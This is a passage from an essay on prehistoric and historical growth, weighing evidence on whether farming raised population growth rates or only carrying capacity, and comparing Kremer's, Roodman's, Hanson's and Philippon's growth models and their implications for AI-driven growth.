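The best evidence that farming raised fertility comes from cemeteries. When women have more children, young people make up a larger share of the population and of the deaths, so a larger share of immature skeletons in a cemetery is a sign of higher fertility. Such skeletons become more common in early farming cemeteries, and researchers have used the increase to estimate how fast the first farmers multiplied, as *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* explains.

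Cemeteries alone don't give a growth rate, because they cannot show how many people died young compared with earlier times. One estimate puts the rise in fertility at two births per woman. If women went from 4.11 births to 6.11 and death rates stayed the same, the population would grow about 1.6% a year and double about every 43 years. No farming population grew that fast for long, so death rates must have risen too, after a delay during which the population grew quickly.

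*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) reports that kind of surge, based on 5,263 radiocarbon dates from 1,330 sites in Italy and its surrounding islands. There are few signs of people until about 8,100 years ago, when the first farmers settled on the south-east coast of Italy. The estimated population then climbed to a peak 7,500 years ago and declined for about a thousand years. It later rose and fell several times, and grew strongly again from 4,200 years ago. Parkinson and colleagues regard the initial boom as lasting, despite these swings. The arrival of farming may or may not have contributed to the later gains, but it did not set off one long period of steady growth.

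The European dates that Zahid and colleagues used come from a study by Stephen Shennan and colleagues, which found that regional populations boomed when farming arrived and later collapsed. An average over thousands of years smooths out the boom and the collapse. Zahid and colleagues accepted that farming might cause short bursts of growth, so their result counts only against a lasting rise in the growth rate.

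Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled what happened when farmers moved into land that foragers already occupied. They adapted equations that ecologists use for competing species. With *H* foragers and *F* farmers, the equations are:

- foragers: d*H*/d*t* = *g*₁*H*(1 − *H*/*K*₁) − *m*₁*HF*
- farmers: d*F*/d*t* = *g*₂*F*(1 − *F*/*K*₂) + *am*₁*HF* − *m*₂*HF*

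Each group grows at its own rate, *g*, when it is small, and more slowly as it approaches its carrying capacity, *K*. The terms with *m* represent the people each group loses through contact with the other, whether they die or move away. A share *a* of the lost foragers become farmers. The farmers' growth rate also includes farmers arriving from elsewhere.

They ran the model thousands of times with different values and kept the runs that best matched radiocarbon dates from three regions.

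| Region | Dates | Farmers outnumber foragers after | Foragers disappear after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 69 | 175 years | 341 years |
| Kyushu, Japan | 58 | 417 years | 523 years |
| Denmark | 102 | 458 years | 735 years |

The figures are averages, and the Danish figure for the foragers' disappearance is doubtful because foragers were still present at the end of more than half the runs that Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues kept. The foragers' typical estimated growth rate was below 1% a year in all three regions. An earlier estimate for farmers on Kyushu was about 2%, enough to multiply a population a hundredfold in 230 years.

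This shows that farmers could fill new land within a few centuries, but it is weak evidence that farming raised the growth rate. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues only tried values between 1.5% and 3.5% a year for the farmers' own growth, and between 0.1% and 2.2% for the foragers', so they largely assumed that farmers grew faster. In Iberia and Denmark, immigration probably explains part of the farmers' growth. The equations also make the farming population level off at *K*₂, so the model cannot test for a lasting rise in growth.

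### How many more people did farming support?

During the 2008 debate, one commenter on Overcoming Bias remembered reading that European land could support 100 times as many farmers as hunters, but when asked, he could not say whether anyone had counted the calories. Vassar thought the difference was much smaller. He calculated that the bison of the Great Plains alone could have fed 5 to 10 million hunters. He guessed that the change to farming multiplied the population three to five times, and that several thousand years of better crops, irrigation and organisation multiplied it another three to five times. Another reader objected that people on foot were bad at hunting bison, and that few people lived on the Plains before they had horses and guns.

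Ancient genomes provide some evidence on this, and for Europe they are closer to Vassar's guess. In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) simulated farmers spreading from Anatolia into central Europe and compared the simulated genetic diversity with that of 67 prehistoric people. In the best match, the farmers' effective population was about five times the foragers', with a 96% chance that the true ratio was between three and seven. Effective population is the size of an idealised population with the same genetic diversity. It is usually well below the number of people alive, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how many more farmers there were.

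This fivefold difference, from ancient genomes, is in how large populations were, while the one Gignoux and colleagues found is in how fast they grew. A one-time fivefold increase, averaged over 4,000 years, is 0.04% a year. Zahid and colleagues report the same rate for early European farmers, so their figure would fit a population that grew fivefold soon after farming arrived and then stopped growing.

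Later farmers may have had smaller populations than the first ones. *Admixture as a source for HLA variation in Neolithic European farming communities* compares early European farmers with a later group. It estimates population size from long stretches of DNA that a person inherited in identical form from both parents, which are more common when the parents are related. The effective population was about 7,570 for the early farmers and 3,371 for the later ones. This fits a boom followed by a decline, but the later farmers might instead have lived in more isolated communities and married closer to home. The sample was also small, with 30 early farmers and 39 later ones.

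### When a level effect looks like a growth effect

A standard equation for population growth makes the difference between the two effects easier to see. Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth with an application to Central West Argentina*, use this version:

d*p*/d*t* = *rp* − *Sp*²/*K*

Here *p* is population, *r* is the fastest rate at which it can grow, *S* is the burden of living together in a society, and *K* measures how much food the land can yield. When *p* is small, the population grows at nearly *r*. It stops growing when the two terms are equal, at *p* = *rK*/*S*. Doubling *K* doubles the final population but leaves *r* unchanged.

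Because *r* is around 1–3% a year, a population catches up with a change in *K* within a few centuries. If it keeps growing by 0.04% or 0.08% a year for thousands of years, *K* must keep rising or *S* must keep falling. Freeman and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Hanson's argument therefore depends on whether farming made carrying capacity rise faster, and for how long, rather than on how fast farmers could have children.

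Suppose that farming eventually lets the world support 100 times as many people, and that carrying capacity climbs to this level at a steady percentage rate over 5,000 years. A hundredfold increase is 6.64 doublings, so the population doubles about every 750 years:

- growth rate: ln(100) / 5,000 = 0.00092, or 0.092% a year
- doubling time: 0.693 / 0.00092 ≈ 750 years

Then growth stops. Someone with records from only those 5,000 years would see steady exponential growth, slightly faster than that of Hanson's farmers, and might conclude that farming had started a new growth mode. But if farming had permanently raised the growth rate, the population would grow another hundredfold in the next 5,000 years instead of staying level.

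The hundredfold rise is also close to Hanson's seven doublings, so its size can't show whether farming raised the growth rate or only the number of people land could feed. The difference would have been whether growth later continued or levelled off, but industry arrived before that became clear.

Capacity could rise for that long because farming spread slowly and people kept improving it. In the model of Freeman and colleagues, people adopt a more productive way of getting food when crowding makes life hard enough. Each change sets off another wave of growth, until people run out of improvements. Freeman and colleagues note that the archaeological record often contains several such waves, and that foragers had them as well as farmers. In *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations* (2024), Freeman, Robinson and colleagues also argue that innovations can fuel nearly exponential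 growth for thousands of years before their effects run out, sometimes leaving a population vulnerable to a severe decline.

The spread of farming alone, however, would probably not produce steady growth. Imagine 100 regions with 10,000 foragers each. Every 50 years one region takes up farming, and its population soon rises to a million. The world population climbs from 1 million to about 50 million in the first 2,500 years, but only doubles to 100 million in the next 2,500. Growth slows because each new region adds the same number of people to an ever larger total. To keep the percentage rate constant, farming would have to spread faster and faster, or existing farmers would have to keep raising their yields.

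Kremer's figures show no such slowdown. Population grew 0.071% a year between 5000 BC and AD 1, and 0.093% between AD 1 and 1800. If those figures were reliable, they would be a good argument that farming did more than lift the world from one fixed level to another. They are consistent with ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), which reports that scholars generally agree world population has grown more or less continuously since farming began. Even continuous growth is not certain, since Vassar doubted that anyone could be sure there were more people in 1650 than in AD 200. Part of the growth after 1500 also came from moving maize and potatoes between continents, which was a separate one-time gain.

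The regional booms are also evidence about Hanson's claim that farming did not immediately increase the number of people land could support. Where farmers arrived with crops and animals that others had already domesticated, as in Italy, the number rose within centuries. Hanson's claim may fit southwest Asia better, because people there took two thousand years or more to turn cultivation into a working way of life. If so, much of the later growth in world population came from taking domesticated crops and animals to new land, which could continue only while suitable land remained.

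## Did growth jump, or had it been accelerating all along?

Hanson's growth modes and a one-time rise in carrying capacity both treat the start of farming as a break with what came before. In the main rival account, growth has been speeding up continuously for as long as people have been inventing things, because a larger population has more ideas and those ideas support a still larger population. Roodman plotted world product against the number of years left until 2050, with both scales logarithmic, and found that the points lie close to a straight line. The farming and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations" around it. If he is right, there was no jump in growth at the start of farming for a single invention to explain.

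### How more people could mean faster growth

The economist whose population figures De Long and Hanson used also worked out the best-known version of this feedback. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, made three assumptions:

- Ideas raise output: Y = A × p^a
- Output becomes people, so income per person stays at subsistence: Y / p = m
- People have ideas: growth rate of A = g × p

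Here Y is output, A the level of technology, p population, m subsistence income and g the inventiveness of the average person. The amount of land is fixed, so the power a is less than 1, and twice as many farmers produce less than twice as much food. The third assumption depends on people being able to copy ideas. Once someone has invented a better plough, everyone can copy it, so inventing it takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a million. Whether more people actually invent more is a separate question.

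Putting the first line into the second gives A × p^(a − 1) = m, or p = (A / m)^(1 / (1 − a)). A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports about 1 / (1 − a) percent more people. If 1 − a, the share of output that goes to landowners, is a third, which Kremer called a generous estimate, that is 3% more people. Adding the third line gives the result:

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − a)

Everything on the right except p is constant, so when the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. If technology instead improved by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of population size, the population would grow exponentially, at a constant rate.

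The third assumption is strong because it makes each person's ideas worth more as technology advances. Kremer also considered a weaker version, in which each person adds a fixed amount to A rather than a fixed percentage. Population growth then rises with p^a, or roughly the two-thirds power of population, so it still accelerates, but less steeply.

### Roodman's equation

Both versions are cases of a more general equation, which Roodman applied to world product:

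growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's main result. If B is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises with size, but less than proportionally. The table shows what happens to an economy whose first doubling takes 900 years.

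| B | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 years | 900 years | 900 years | never |
| 0.55 | 900 years | 615 years | 420 years | about 2,840 years |
| 1 | 900 years | 450 years | 225 years | 1,800 years |

With any B above 0, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The number of years until output becomes infinite is 1 / (B × the current growth rate). An economy growing 1% a year with a B of 0.5 has 200 years left, the figure AI Impacts reached from De Long's data. The AI Impacts analysis implies a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

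In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth left that path in the 1960s. Roodman takes a predicted date for infinite output as a sign that something the equation leaves out, such as limited natural resources, must start to matter before then.

He also added to the equation a constant rate of loss or gain that does not depend on size, and a random shock at every moment whose effects carry forward. For example, a plague that halves the economy also slows later growth, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Kremer's statistical method gave each observation a separate error and so missed this effect.

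In Roodman's preferred estimate, which starts in 10,000 BC and uses one observation per decade after 1950, B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05) and the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047. He dated the paper June 2020. The text posted to a preprint server in May 2026 has the same date and the same data, which end in 2019, so these are still his current results.

The estimate of B is fairly robust to changes in the data. Starting a million years ago, or using yearly figures after 1950, gives values from 0.43 to 0.63. Roodman also raised and lowered all the figures according to how uncertain they were, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median year stayed between 2043 and 2050.

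The date is less stable when later data are added. With data that stop in 2000, the same method gives 2031, sixteen years earlier than with data through 2019. The date moved later because growth was slower than the formula above implies. With a B of 0.55, an economy 28 years from infinite output should already be growing about 6.5% a year, but world product grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

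The preferred estimate cannot show whether growth jumped between foragers and farmers, because it starts in 10,000 BC, around the time when people in southwest Asia began to sow seed. Roodman's longer series covers that change, but the equation does poorly there. When the simulation starts a million years ago, the fitted model gives humanity only about a 2% chance of ever taking off. In 99 simulated histories, one population took off and the other 98 never escaped decline. Roodman allows that people may have been lucky, but he also suspects that a single set of constants cannot describe life both before and after language.

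One of Roodman's simulations shows how a gradual process can look like a jump. He built a model economy in which technology, capital, population and education all grow by using part of the economy's output, and all wear out. Population started at 1 and everything else at 0.03117. Almost nothing happened for thousands of years, and then output exploded around 1800. When everything else started at 0.03107 instead, the economy shrank and never recovered. Roodman chose 0.03117 to make the explosion come at about the right date, so the simulation is not evidence that history went this way. But it shows that a sudden takeoff after a long period of near-stagnation doesn't require a special invention.

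### The argument of 2020

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel tested Kremer's claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming to the twentieth century. He found very little evidence for it from before industrialization. He agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thought this could just as well have been a one-off change.

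Kremer's own population figures show why the claim is doubtful. The last column of the table is the yearly growth rate per billion people, allowing for the rise in population during each period. If the growth rate were proportional to population, this figure would be the same in every row.

| Period | Population at the start | Growth a year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000–1000 BC | 7 million | 0.07% | 4.1% |
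| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% | 1.4% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% | 0.4% |
| 1750–1950 | 720 million | 0.63% | 0.5% |
| 1950–1990 | 2.5 billion | 1.9% | 0.5% |

From AD 1 onwards, the ratio of growth rate to population changes by a factor of only two or three while the growth rate rises about fortyfold, so Kremer's rule works fairly well. The rule fails for earlier dates. Between 4000 BC and AD 1500, the population grew sixtyfold, but its growth rate rose and fell without a clear trend. That looks more like Hanson's farming mode, with one roughly constant rate, than like steady acceleration. The early figures are mostly guesses, which is as much a problem for Hanson as for Kremer.

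Garfinkel also estimated the exponent, Roodman's B, from population figures up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1, but it includes 0, which means a constant growth rate, and nearly reaches Roodman's 0.55. Roodman objected that ruling out 1 was too easy a test, since growth accelerates towards infinity with any B above 0. These estimates are therefore consistent with either a constant growth rate or a slowly rising one before 1700.

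Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but drew a different conclusion. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, and showed that an error of a factor of two in the population of AD 1 is enough to determine whether growth appears to accelerate. Suppose the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. Ten thousand years of growth at that rate before AD 1 would have multiplied it 13,000-fold, which is far too much, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, growth at that rate would have multiplied it a hundredfold over the earlier ten thousand years, which is plausible, so there is no sign of acceleration.

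Setting those centuries aside, Christiano still thought gradual acceleration was more likely, for two reasons. The first was simplicity. A curve made of three exponentials has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Hanson's preferred curve has eight: three growth rates, three sizes, and a power for each of the two transitions. Roodman's model has four, including one for the size of the random shocks. In Hanson's comparison, a single hyperbola fitted much worse than his own curve, but it had fewer numbers to adjust and no random shocks to explain the gaps between curve and data.

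Christiano's second reason was the record after 1500, where the data are best. The growth rate rose century after century, as expected if growth accelerated gradually but not if it moved through a series of constant rates. He suspected that people take the idea of three separate growth modes seriously mainly because they grew up hearing about an agricultural and an industrial revolution.

Garfinkel replied that a change from one mode to another could easily take several centuries, and that growth shouldn't be expected to follow a neat curve while the change spreads unevenly around the world. He also attributed much of the growth after 1500 to the one-time gain from maize and potatoes. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory of separate modes harder to test, because three centuries of rising growth can't count against the theory if a transition can last that long and take any shape.

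Garfinkel favoured distinct eras because growth seemed to have different causes in each. Farmers cleared land, bred better crops and built up herds of working animals, while foragers who kept moving could not accumulate much property. He did not insist on Hanson's constant rates, though. Of the alternatives to steady acceleration, he thought the most likely was that growth in each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit.

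Christiano partly agreed about farming, accepting that total growth could speed up once people produced more food than they found, much as in Hanson's sum of exponentials. He knew of no equally good reason for a later break. He thought industry had too many possible causes, and if seven things each change at their own time, the overall change is gradual. So the two sides were closer than their long argument suggests on farming, the jump that matters most for Hanson's 250-fold figure.

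Roodman complained that hardly anyone who fits curves to this history states how the real figures may differ from the curve. Without such a statement, any curve fits, because the researcher can blame every gap on error. The usual assumption is that errors are independent. If a curve levels off in 1950 while the population keeps climbing, every error after 1950 has the same sign, so the errors aren't independent and the curve must have the wrong shape. Kremer did check his errors for such patterns.

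The errors in Roodman's model also follow a pattern. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher than the model predicted, and from 1960 onwards each observation is lower in the predicted range than the one before. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it implied about a one in ten chance of output as high as 1820's. The 1820 figure was therefore a mild surprise, but Roodman conceded that growth may well speed up in episodes.

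He had also tested his model against a single constant growth rate for the whole of history, which neither Hanson nor Garfinkel believes in, rather than against Hanson's model. His results are strong evidence against a constant rate, but they don't show that smooth acceleration fits the data better than two or three separate rates.

### Growth in constant steps

Some economists now doubt that technology grows exponentially. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, usually rises by the same amount each year. Economists normally assume that it rises by the same percentage.

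If American productivity in 1947 counts as 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5% growth at first. After forty years productivity had doubled, so the same increase was 1.25% growth, and after sixty years it was 1%.

Jones and colleagues compared the two models by using each to make repeated ten-year forecasts of productivity from data that began in 1890. They started out 90% confident in the exponential model, and the forecasts changed this little until about 1970. After that, the evidence shifted strongly towards the additive model, in which productivity grows in constant steps, and by 2022 they were almost certain of it. The additive model also gave better forecasts for all but one of the 23 countries in their main dataset. The evidence was less clear for China, where productivity took off around 1980.

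In *Additive Growth*, an earlier version of the work, Philippon (2023) found that the steps themselves grew around 1650, 1830 and 1930. He followed the most advanced economy back to 1550, using Britain until 1930 and the United States after that. The table shows his steps, with productivity in 1930 set to 1, and the growth rates are calculated from them.

| Period | Step each year | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
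|---|---|---|---|
| 1550–1650 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1650–1830 | 0.001 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.005 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2019 | 0.042 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

This is a third possible pattern, in which growth jumps, as in Hanson's account, but the percentage rate falls again after each jump instead of staying at its new level. Philippon connects the later jumps with the spread of new general-purpose technologies. Electricity and the internal combustion engine were decades old by 1930, when factories and households were adopting them on a large scale. A jump may therefore come long after the invention behind it.

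The evidence for the early part of the record is weak. Nobody measured British productivity in 1700, so Philippon estimated it from income per person, and he described the assumptions this required as "heroic". One was that people worked the same hours throughout, although there is evidence that they worked more as industry developed. The evidence for a break around 1930 is much stronger. The break appears even when only American data are used, so it does not result from switching countries in the data, and a formal test dates it to 1933.

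None of this covers farming, since the series starts more than ten thousand years after farming began. But if farming had raised productivity in constant steps of this kind, population growth would have been fastest soon after people took it up and then slowed. Kremer's figures, which may not be reliable, show no such slowdown between 4000 BC and AD 1.

Constant steps also conflict less with Kremer's theory than they seem to. In his weaker version, each person adds a fixed amount to technology, so growth is additive if the population is constant, and the steps grow only because the population grows. In Philippon's theoretical model, too, a larger population can have more ideas and so take larger steps. But American steps have stayed about the same size since the 1930s, even though the number of researchers has risen greatly.

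### The slowdown since about 1960

World population growth peaked at 2% a year in the 1960s. According to Roodman, it has since fallen to about 1%, and the average number of births per woman fell from 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. World product also stopped accelerating. All the models therefore have to account for why the most recent and best-measured part of the record differs from the centuries just before it.

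In Kremer's simple model, income stays at subsistence because population catches up with any improvement at once. In a fuller version of his model, population takes time to catch up, and technology eventually improves so fast that income rises. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to more people, and so to more inventors, and growth stops accelerating. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also combined growth theory with falling birth rates to explain both the long acceleration and 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the richest countries.

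This explains the slowdown in total output better than it explains the steadiness of income growth. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth has fallen from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. If population growth drives progress, it is odd that income growth stayed so steady. Roodman argues that steady growth is the real puzzle. When he let every input in a standard growth model depend on output, the economy generally either sped up without limit or declined. He says economists get steady growth by assuming that something outside the model grows steadily.

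His own equation does not explain the slowdown. Its only variable is the size of the economy, so it gives the same result whether an economy turns its output into inventors or into larger houses. Kremer's fuller model separates the two cases, but he published it in 1993, some twenty years after population growth had begun to fall. Because he already knew about the slowdown, the model's fit to it is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been.

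Jones and colleagues argue that economists were wrong to expect productivity to keep growing at a constant percentage rate. If productivity instead rises by a constant amount each year, its percentage growth rate should fall, and nothing went wrong in the 1970s to cause the slowdown. Their model explains the slowdown in American productivity with fewer assumptions than the others. It doesn't by itself explain what happened to world product, which also depends on population, capital and how quickly poorer countries catch up.

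Hanson's modes fit a long period of steady growth more naturally than Roodman's equation does, because each mode is a period of steady growth. But his preferred curve did not predict this period, since it had growth still rising towards 11% a year. The slowdown therefore counts against Roodman's equation as a description of the last sixty years and against Hanson's forecast, but it is weak evidence on whether farming was a jump.

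### What would tell the models apart

Better population estimates for the farming era would help most. In Kremer's figures, the population rose 34-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1. If growth is proportional to population, the growth rate should also have risen 34-fold. With Roodman's B of 0.55, it should have risen about sevenfold. If Hanson is right, it should hardly have changed once farmers were the majority. Estimates of the growth rate at the beginning and end of that period, each accurate to within a factor of two, could distinguish a sevenfold rise from none.

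Researchers would need figures that are not all based on the same few guesses. Christiano thought that China's population records were the only series in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that could count as evidence on their own. He judged that gradual acceleration fitted them well enough, allowing for noise. Roodman considered studying continents separately, which would give several independent histories instead of one, but gave up the idea because the figures for the Americas before 1492 were too few and too uncertain, and because Eurasia dominates the world total.

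If growth accelerated gradually, foragers in the last few thousand years before farming should already have been multiplying much faster than the average for the previous two million years. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado were doing so, with their population doubling about every 1,700 years. This fits gradual acceleration better than it fits Hanson's single hunting mode, although a warming climate could also explain it.

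The next large speed-up, if there is one, would be easier to interpret because statisticians would measure it as it happened. Hanson's account implies that growth would settle at a new constant rate, while Roodman's equation implies that the rate would keep rising as the economy grew. If productivity rises by constant amounts, the percentage growth rate would jump when those amounts became larger and then decline. Data from the first few doublings after the speed-up would be better evidence of which pattern growth follows than all the population estimates for the ancient world.

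### Why both views allow faster growth

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that the case for expecting AI to transform the economy doesn't require Roodman to be right and Hanson wrong, though people who make that case often cite steady acceleration. Everyone agrees that the industrial era has been far shorter than earlier eras and has grown far faster. Whether this came from gradual acceleration or a new mode, growth could speed up again, because the acceleration could resume or another mode could follow.

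The forecasts also differ less than the theories behind them. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047. Hanson expected a new growth mode within about a century, probably with a doubling time of weeks. He calculated that even if output took two years to double in the next mode, and the mode lasted for twenty doublings, more than any earlier one, it would be over in forty years. If modes keep following one another, each growing a hundred times faster than the one before and lasting for a similar number of doublings, output reaches infinity in finite time, as it does on a hyperbola.

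The two views differ on what must happen before growth can accelerate again. If Kremer's feedback drove the earlier acceleration, growth slowed because extra output stopped producing extra inventors. Machines that could do research would restore that link, since money could buy more of them. This is a reason to expect faster growth from AI in particular, but only if the machines can add to the supply of new ideas as well as raise output. Hanson's model has no such condition, and it doesn't identify which technology would start the next growth mode.

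Cold Takes accepts that the case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker if history consisted of separate growth modes, because there is no strong reason to expect a few modes to follow any pattern. Garfinkel's doubts about steady acceleration similarly led him to think there was less reason to expect an explosion than many people had supposed. Christiano had never drawn a stronger conclusion from the growth curve than "maybe, maybe not", but he still considered that an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

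The same instability means that a model in which growth feeds on itself can end in a crash as well as a boom. Roodman reran his simulated economy with natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. As output began to explode, the resources collapsed and output fell to zero. He hoped this was unrealistic, since people would presumably react before it happened, but he thought economists had paid too little attention to both explosive growth and collapse.

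## Do more people produce more progress, or does it depend on how knowledge accumulates?

Kremer assumes in his growth equation that a hundred times as many people have a hundred times as many ideas. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky thought this unlikely for early farmers, "especially in the age before writing and telephones".

He didn't explain further, but the mention of writing and telephones suggests two reasons. People who never hear from one another repeat each other's discoveries. If a thousand villages each work out how to keep mice away from stored grain, the world has gained only one idea. People also lose ideas that nobody records. If only two families in a valley know how to treat a sick goat, the valley can lose the treatment in one bad winter.

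Yudkowsky also compared two changes: replacing one forager with a hundred farmers who occasionally think about a subject, and replacing those hundred farmers with one person who thinks about it for a whole lifetime. He suspected that the second change adds more to cumulative thought, but he offered no evidence.

Some invented numbers show how he could be right. A hundred farmers who each think about a subject for an hour a month together spend 1,200 hours a year on it, which is similar to the 2,000 or so a full-time specialist might spend. But suppose it takes 500 hours to learn what other people have already worked out. The specialist learns it in three months, while each farmer needs more than forty years, so the farmers would spend nearly all their time rediscovering things.

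The argument is weaker for knowledge that people gain by trial rather than by thought. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues that ordinary people who choose and pass on practices over generations can produce better solutions than any single genius could. One of its examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and becomes edible after long soaking and toasting. Harmful amounts of cyanide are too small to taste, so even a clever cook would have no obvious reason to keep all the steps. Much of farming is similar, because every field is a trial of some seed in some soil. A hundred times as many farmers run far more trials, whether or not they think about them.

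### Chess, science and extra people

Yudkowsky (2013) claimed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that human science and engineering "scale over time better than over population", meaning that an extra decade achieves much more than extra researchers.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1999 chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played the public over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with several strong young players coordinating them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky blamed the result partly on slow communication, because a player who had analysed a position carefully could only describe that understanding to others, not copy it into a hundred other heads.

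The game is poor evidence, as he acknowledged in a footnote. Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, so he could follow his opponents' thinking without revealing his own. Most of the voters were also too weak at chess to add anything.

His argument about science is more serious. The number of scientists grew enormously in the twentieth century, but he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He considered several explanations. Problems may get harder at about the rate that fields add people. Discoveries may have to wait for earlier discoveries, however many people work on them. An organisation may allow only one to five people to be important, so others stop trying. He leaned towards blaming scientific bureaucracy, but admitted that the sociology of science was not his field.

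*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a study of how players' opening moves changed over the centuries, cites a similar finding by economists that innovation has not kept pace with the number of scientists or with research spending. But it is hard to tell from such data whether researchers are duplicating effort or facing harder problems. The data also provide little evidence about farmers in 5000 BC, who had no organized research funding and whose easiest problems were still unsolved. Large populations did pull ahead of small ones, which would not have happened if progress were constant regardless of the number of people.

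### A formula with duplication and forgetting

A simple formula, offered only as an illustration, separates the two reasons for doubting that more people mean proportionally more progress:

new knowledge per year = c × L^λ − μ × A

Here L is the number of people, A is the stock of knowledge, μ is the share of it that people forget each year, and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. When λ is 1, everyone's ideas are new, so a hundred times as many people have a hundred times as many useful ideas. When λ is 0.5, they have only ten times as many, because the square root of 100 is 10, and the other 90% of their ideas duplicate someone else's.

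Forgetting limits how much people can know. The stock stops growing when people lose ideas as fast as they have them, which happens at A = c × L^λ / μ. Suppose a population has 10 new ideas a year and forgets 1% of its knowledge a year. It ends up with 1,000 ideas. If it then finds a way to forget only 0.5% a year, the stock climbs to 2,000:

| Years after forgetting halves | Stock of ideas | Net gain a year | Growth rate |
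|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 139 | 1,500 | 2.5 | 0.17% |
| 277 | 1,750 | 1.25 | 0.07% |
| 416 | 1,875 | 0.6 | 0.03% |

Better memory, like a single rise in population, therefore raises the level of knowledge but speeds up its growth only for a time. In this formula, knowledge keeps growing only if the population keeps growing or forgetting keeps falling.

The formula leaves out the possibility that old ideas help people find new ones. Kremer included it in a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which new technology per year is proportional to L^λ × A^φ, where L is population and A is the existing stock of technology. He argued that φ can't be above 1, because growth would then have kept accelerating through the twentieth century. Given that limit, he could match his population data only if λ was about 1 or more. When he also fitted the equation to modern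 growth, with productivity rising 2% a year and population 1%, he got a λ of 1.2 and a φ of 0.4. At that λ, a hundred times as many people add about 250 times as much technology a year from the same starting stock. This could happen if people in larger populations specialise more and learn more from each other.

That estimate assumes population growth has been proportional to population, a rule that fails before AD 1. Replacing Kremer's exponent of 1 with Roodman's 0.55 in the same two equations gives a λ of about 0.66, so a hundred times as many people produce about 21 times as much progress. The answer to Yudkowsky's question is therefore 250 or 21, depending on how one reads the same unreliable population history, and better evidence has to come from comparing separate societies.

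### Regions separated by rising seas

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. Kremer treated this as a natural experiment. If more people produce more technology, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have had the most advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them after 1492.

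The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a small island north-east of Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

Kremer calculated that if population had no effect, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order only one time in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it one in 120. He also set his simple model to reproduce the population density of the Old World in 1500 and compared its results for the other regions with estimates:

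| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model puts the population density of the Americas at less than a sixth of the estimate, even though the estimate is itself low. It also requires population to grow 3.35% a year for every billion people, about six times the rate that fits world population since 1750. Kremer thought poor data, differences in land and the slow spread of technology might explain the mismatch.

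The odds of one in 24 are weaker evidence than they seem, because they assume that every order would have been equally likely if population had no effect. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals, more climates and more neighbours to learn from, any of which could put it ahead.

Kremer's other examples suggest that contact mattered a lot. Britain became an island around 5500 BC and fell behind the continent. Immigrants brought farming there around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC, so the people of Britain gained those technologies without waiting for their own population to grow until someone on the island invented them.

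### What happened in Tasmania

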